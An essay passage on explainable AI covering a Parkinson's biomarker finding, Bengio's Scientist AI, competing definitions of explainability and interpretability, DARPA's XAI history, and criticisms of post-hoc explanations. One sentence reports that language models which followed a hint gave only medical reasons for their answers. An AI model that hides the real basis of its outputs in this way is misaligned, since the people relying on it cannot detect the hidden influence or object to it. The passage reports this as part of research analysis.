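This is a sensible way to confirm a finding from inside a model, because the simple model makes the claim about fragment length explicit and the second group makes the result less likely to come from quirks of the first. The combined model was no better than guessing at detecting Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), so it probably isn't just picking up general brain damage. But with only 25 people, the confidence intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be better than methylation. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering such a model, which seems premature.

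Results from the second group tentatively confirmed only an association between fragment length and the disease. Goodfire notes that fragment length might reflect the disease itself or might be correlated with something else about the patients or the samples. Studies of larger groups were under way, and establishing a biological mechanism would take laboratory experiments.

A blood test can be useful without a known mechanism, as long as it works on new patients. Fragment length could therefore be a good biomarker even if it is only a by-product of dying cells. A drug developer needs to understand the mechanism, because changing the length of the fragments might not help the patient.

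Other researchers are automating the search. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to extract features from networks trained on clinical data, translate these features into standard medical concepts and evaluate how useful they are for discovery. Such a system could produce far more hypotheses than people can find by hand, but each causal hypothesis would still need its own test.

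### A system that proposes theories

Everyone in the previous examples trained a model to predict and then searched it for explanations. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system designed from the start to explain the world. Their main motive is safety, since they think a system that only explains and predicts would be less dangerous than one that acts on goals.

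The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty. Instead of choosing one theory T, the system should weight each by its probability given the data:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(answer | question, T).

Suppose the system assigns equal probability to two theories about the invented school. In one, Portuguese helps with maths, and 70% of students would pass maths after the lessons. In the other, regular study explains the whole association, and 50% would pass. The system would output 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%, and could also report that the theories predict different pass rates. More records of the same kind wouldn't change the theories' probabilities, because both theories fit them equally well.

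An experiment would help. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could also design experiments, and here the obvious one is to teach a few randomly chosen students until they pass Portuguese. If eight out of ten then pass maths, this result is about 5.3 times as probable if Portuguese helps as it is if study explains everything:

(0.7⁸ × 0.3²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 5.3.

The probability that Portuguese helps rises from 50% to about 84%, and the forecast for the whole school from 60% to about 67%.

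Anyone can check this sum when there are only two theories, but a real system would have to consider too many to calculate it exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore plan to approximate it with neural networks. They expect the theories to be understandable, as theories in human science tend to be, and users could ask for the reasons behind each step. The networks that generate the theories and estimate their probabilities could still be as hard to read as any other neural networks, in which case the system would explain the world without being transparent itself.

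Like a language model, a network trained to approximate the formula might arrive at 67% by some shortcut and present a theory that had little to do with it. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the correct probabilities, but a user who sees only the theory and the number can't tell how close it is. The theory is easier to check than the network, though. If the theory is that Portuguese helps with maths, the school can teach Portuguese to another hundred randomly chosen students and count how many pass, without knowing how the system arrived at its 84%.

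## Why the word explainability is used loosely

People who agreed on every detail of Scientist AI could still disagree about whether it is explainable, because the field has no settled meaning for the word.

### Definitions that conflict

According to Rudin, "explainable" machine learning usually means building a second, simpler model to imitate a black box that has already been trained. In this usage, a model needs explaining only because people can't read it. An "interpretable" model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that makes it useful to someone or keeps it consistent with what people know about the subject.

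Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use the words very differently. They call a model interpretable to the extent that people can follow, or at least approximate, how it gets from inputs to outputs. They call it explainable if people can also connect what they learn from this to existing knowledge of the subject. They consider explainability harder to achieve and more meaningful. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if its constant G had a different value, because the formula would have the same form.

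*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) notes that many authors treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) found two opposing views among authors who distinguish them. Some think a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default. Others think that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that some interpretable models don't yield valid explanations.

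"Transparency" is also used loosely. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, lists three uses: the opposite of opacity, a model that people can read without a post-hoc method, and code that the public can inspect. If Rudin is right that COMPAS would be readable once published, it is transparent in the second sense but not in the third. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word in a fourth sense, for information about how people designed, tested and govern a system.

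Two further definitions of explainability depend on the audience. Fleisher calls a system explainable if it comes with an explanation that enables the people concerned to understand why it made a decision. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Esposito (2023) requires the system itself to give its users explanations they can make sense of.

The formula from the section on transparent models, blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100, is a convenient test case. It detects an invented disease perfectly, and it includes age only as a correction.

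| What "explainable" means | Is the formula explainable? |
|---|---|
| A second model imitates it after training (common usage, according to Rudin) | No, because nobody needs a second model to read it |
| The same as "interpretable" | Yes, because anyone can redo the sum |
| People can connect its parts to knowledge of the subject (Gambhir and colleagues) | Only once someone realises that the age term corrects for normal ageing |
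| It comes with an explanation that the people concerned can understand (Fleisher) | Perhaps for a doctor who knows about ageing, but not for a patient who sees only the formula |
| It gives users explanations they can make sense of (Esposito) | No, unless someone adds a program that answers questions about it |

A neural network with the same outputs and a LIME imitation attached would be explainable in the first sense, but people might not be able to connect any part of it to medicine. Even the physicists' definition, which comes closest to the world, is about the formula, so we can know why the formula includes age without knowing why anyone gets the disease.

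### Can a model be explainable but not interpretable?

Gambhir and colleagues sort models by interpretability and explainability, and conclude that models that are explainable but not interpretable generally don't exist, because people have to identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to what they know. In Rudin's vocabulary, this combination is the normal case, since explainable machine learning is about models that nobody can read.

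One of the physicists' examples is a very precise prediction about the strong force, which holds the particles in atomic nuclei together. The calculation involves integrals that are almost impossible to solve. Physicists can still see how the result changes with the strength of the force, and this partial interpretation lets them explain the result using the underlying theory. Another example is a neural network that imitates a slow physical simulation. Nobody can follow its inner workings, but researchers can vary the noise in its inputs, try extreme cases and compare its behaviour with the physics it is supposed to imitate.

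The claim follows almost directly from how Gambhir and colleagues define explainability, which starts with a model that someone has already interpreted. It is weaker than it sounds, because observing how outputs respond to inputs counts as interpreting, even without looking inside the model. It is therefore hard to find a model that can't be interpreted at all. Gambhir and colleagues list AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as neither interpretable nor explainable. Yet a footnote in their paper explains its predictions by a biological fact built into its design: parts of a protein that lie close together have related histories of mutation. Interpretability and explainability seem to be matters of degree, and Gambhir and colleagues describe the two as correlated.

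### How researchers use the word

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveys 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. All of them have "explainable", "interpretable" or one of the related nouns in the abstract. A language model classified them as mainly about explaining models, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

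| What the paper did | Share of 617 papers |
|---|---|
| Proposed a new method | 77% |
| Claimed to evaluate faithfulness | 56% |
| Proposed a new way to measure explanations | about 17% |
| Gave any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve | 11% |
| Included a study with users | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate. A paper without a formal definition may also give a clear one in ordinary words. Still, about 20% of the papers emphasised theory, and on closer inspection the theory was mostly about side issues.

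One survey asked 34 researchers and practitioners about the goals of a recent project, and let them choose several. Understanding patterns in data and increasing trust were each a goal for 58.8%, debugging for 52.9%, and complying with regulations for only 8.8%. Feature attribution was the most popular kind of method, used by 70.6%. Many respondents therefore wanted to learn about their data, but most used methods that mainly describe a model. "Patterns in data" could also mean associations or causes, and the published result doesn't separate the two.

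In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people at companies and universities who work on explaining language software. Seven thought "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Ten associated explainability with explaining a model's outputs, which one of them said was possible whatever the model's inner workings, and ten associated interpretability with understanding the model itself. The academics' definitions varied more than the practitioners', which is striking because academics might be expected to have standardised the terms. Dhaini and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to represent the whole field.

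### Why one word covers so much

The reason is partly historical. Early AI systems reasoned with rules that people could more or less read, and they could print the steps that led to a conclusion. If a doctor had written the rule "fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis", the printout was both an accurate record of the computation and a piece of medical reasoning, so nobody needed separate words for the two. A neural network's weights can also be printed, but a doctor wouldn't recognise any medical reasoning in them.

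The American military research agency DARPA made "explainable AI" the name of a field. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, its call for research proposals of August 2016, states that people who depend on AI systems should be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them. The call suggests three strategies:

- changing neural networks so that they learn features which are easier to explain
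- using other techniques to learn "more structured, interpretable, or causal models"
- imitating any black box with a simpler model, as LIME does, perhaps with the help of "story generation" to "rationalize" its reasoning

The programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, could fund both a causal model of a disease and a plausible story about a black box under the same label, although the two have little in common.

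Slides from November 2017 by the programme's manager, David Gunning, are also called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They list questions that users might ask, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" These questions need different evidence. For example, a record of past errors may be the best answer to the second, though it contains no reasons. The slides describe an explanation as something that "justifies" a recommendation, and propose to measure its success by users' ratings, trust, task performance and ability to predict the system.

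The word "appropriately" matters because the aim was never to make people trust everything. But an explanation of the model, an explanation of the world or an empty phrase can all make people feel trust. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. A researcher who measures only trust therefore has little reason to specify what an explanation is about.

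The EU adopted the GDPR at the same time, in 2016, and Afroogh and colleagues think its supposed "right to explanation" made explainable AI a compliance matter for companies. The law's influence may be mostly indirect, on funding and on how researchers introduce their papers, since only three of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed named compliance as a goal.

Researchers have also used "explanation" to mean whatever their algorithms produce. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, describe a typical paper. It opens with the claim that models are black boxes and that people need explanations for trust or debugging. It then presents some mathematics, some attractive pictures and a benchmark created for the paper, on which the new method performs best. Mittelstadt also finds it confusing that researchers call a simple imitation of a model an explanation,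 because philosophers of science generally use the word for statements about the causes of something. He considers the imitation a tool from which people can derive such statements.

The word's meaning broadens further because different audiences want different things from an explanation. A developer may want to find a bug, and a rejected applicant may want to know whom to complain to. Mittelstadt reports that Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute distinguish six kinds of explanation. One covers the rationale for a decision. The others cover who is responsible, which data people used, and what they did about fairness, safety and the system's effects on society. An organisation could provide these five without knowing how the model reached its output.

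The word "why" was ambiguous before computers existed. If someone says it will rain and a friend asks why, "because the barometer is falling" gives a reason to believe it, while "because moist air is rising over the hills" gives a cause. In conversation this rarely causes trouble, because the friend can ask again. One DARPA slide shows a network labelling a picture as a downy woodpecker and giving the bird's colouring and the red spot on its head as the reason. The spot doesn't make the bird a woodpecker, but the explanation could mean either that the network responded to the spot or only that birdwatchers identify the species by it.

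### The case that the field misleads people

Afroogh and colleagues argue that explainable AI explains the model by default but is used in ways that encourage conclusions about the world. They concede that explaining the world may not be the field's explicit aim. But researchers apply these methods in medicine and climate science and describe the results as "reasons" and "decision factors", and companies sell the methods as help with real decisions. Afroogh and colleagues also suggest that a field concerned only with models would have no reason to seek doctors' trust.

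A pathologist who looks at a heatmap of a tissue sample may read into it human reasoning that the network never did. A radiologist who has found a lesion in a mammogram has to decide whether to take a biopsy, but even a perfect heatmap would only highlight the same lesion. In one study, a language model chose protocols for brain scans. Deleting the words that Integrated Gradients had highlighted made its performance much worse, so those words did matter to the model. But expert reviewers found that they were often generic terms and that the clinically decisive ones were missing.

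The distinction is useful in the last example because the attributions may have explained a bad model well, or they may have missed words that the model also used. As Afroogh and colleagues point out, users then have to debug both the model and the explanation. But the reviewers' complaint alone isn't evidence against the attributions, because the model may not have used what is clinically decisive.

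Their wider criticism is of post-hoc explanations of complex models for end users, not of readable models. They argue that a faithful explanation of a large network is too complicated for most users, and that one users can follow leaves out or distorts what the network does. They also present this as a logical paradox. A second model that imitated the network perfectly would leave nothing to explain, much as Rudin argued, and an imperfect one would need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on.

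The regress seems avoidable. We can measure how often an imitation disagrees with the original, and for which inputs, without building another imitation. An incomplete explanation can also fully answer a particular question. For example, someone whose loan application failed because of a typing error only needs to know about that error.

Fleisher has a more general reply to critics who think an imitation can only rationalise. Scientists often learn from idealised models that are false in some respects, such as a model of a falling ball that ignores air resistance. LIME's simple imitation could help people understand a network in the same way, even though it works differently inside and sometimes gives different outputs. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a physicist knows roughly when air resistance matters, whereas a user of LIME may not know where the imitation fails. Afroogh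 and colleagues note that imitations tend to be least accurate for borderline cases, which people often want explained.

They would rather have experts test AI systems thoroughly and certify them, much as doctors safely prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. They would keep the study of models' internals as a separate, technical subject. They also think that a system that was always right would need no explanation in practice. This may be true if people need explanations only to decide whether to trust an output. But the stroke model's 15% figure in the first section was exactly right, and the person still had good reason to ask what would lower the risk. Answering that question requires an explanation of the world, which neither testing nor certifying the model would provide.

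A correct account of how a neural network computes an output is a scientific explanation even if it includes no medical facts, because the network is itself a real thing that people can experiment on. Afroogh and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that explanations in a scientific field can't be independent of the world its models are about.

### The case for a flexible word

Pluralists think it is normal for explanations to vary with their purpose and audience. Freiesleben and König reject the idea of one best method, and show that two purposes can require opposite things of the same method. If an applicant wants a loan, a counterfactual explanation shouldn't include a lower age, because she can't become younger. If she suspects discrimination, a change in age may be the most important thing to include. They conclude that an explanation method can serve many purposes but must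 serve at least one, and that its inventors should show how.

Even Rudin, who wants stricter language, thinks interpretability depends so much on the subject that no single definition could cover it. For example, a short list of rules may be an ideal model for criminal records but useless for photographs.

Pragmatists can also point out that people find these methods useful. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents said explanations had helped significantly and 32.4% said moderately. But people who had found explanations helpful may have been more willing to take part. Also, 23.5% of respondents either hadn't checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

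Esposito offers the most radical defence. She thinks people confuse explaining a system with making it transparent, and therefore believe they must choose between powerful systems and explainable ones. When we ask a colleague to explain a decision, we expect a reformulation that lets us respond, object or ask for more, not access to their neurons or all their thoughts. She considers it a double standard to demand that algorithms reveal their inner processes. An explanation can, and in most cases will, use different information from what the machine used.

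Esposito is right that explaining a system doesn't require seeing inside it, and Vaassen's point about testing a system from outside supports her. But the explanation has to be true of the system. When language models followed a hint but gave only medical reasons for their answers, their explanations met Esposito's standard for success, because a doctor could understand, question and discuss those reasons. Yet a doctor who doesn't know about the hint can't object to it, so the explanations don't give the control Esposito wants.

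Freiesleben and König accept that people often justify their actions without giving the actual reasons, and may not know them. They don't think this justifies accepting the same from machines. We can also run a model a thousand times with one entry changed, which we can't do with a person.

Esposito acknowledges that a successful explanation shows that users can make sense of what the machine communicates, but doesn't guarantee that they will use the results well. Zhong, who also treats explaining as communication, adds that describing an association doesn't necessarily identify a cause, however well the audience understands the description.

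### Repairing or replacing the word

The most modest remedy, proposed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, is for researchers to say first what an explanation is for, such as debugging or scientific insight, and then what it must achieve and how to test it. One objection is that good definitions may emerge later, as theory did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the meantime, since its predictions kept improving, and that research on explanations has no comparable measure.

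A second remedy is to name the object of the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) adopts the term "explanandum", Latin for "what is to be explained", and says this is usually a model or a model's decision. It calls the result, such as a heatmap, the "explanans", and reserves "explanation" for the process that produces it. This removes one ambiguity, although few people outside the field would call an algorithm an explanation. Tull and colleagues' labels for questions about the model and questions about the world also identify what is being explained, with fewer Latin terms.

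Defining terms within one field also helps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) defines seven terms for the analysis of tissue samples and gives each a core question, an example and a criterion for judging it. Differing definitions become a problem when fields work together. A physicist who follows Gambhir and colleagues and a computer scientist who follows Rudin could both write "explainable" in a joint paper and mean different things.

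The third remedy is to drop the word. Rudin proposes calling many post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since they show how a model's predictions vary with its features and may not show how it calculates them. Afroogh and colleagues put "explanation" in quotation marks throughout and want people to call debugging tools by that name. This works quite well for LIME, but much less well for a bank that tells an applicant its actual rule, because that is an explanation by any ordinary standard. Organisations also can't drop the word because the EU's AI Act uses it for something they owe to people.

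Each of these remedies would improve a sentence like "Our explainable model shows that asthma protects pneumonia patients." A writer who had to state the question would need to decide between forecasting deaths under current care and choosing whom to send home. Naming the object might lead the writer to say that changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" lowers the model's output. Without the word "explainable", the sentence could say that predicted death rates were lower for patients with asthma at these hospitals. A doctor who read either of the last two versions would still have to find out what treatment those patients got, but would be less likely to think that the model's output had already settled the question.
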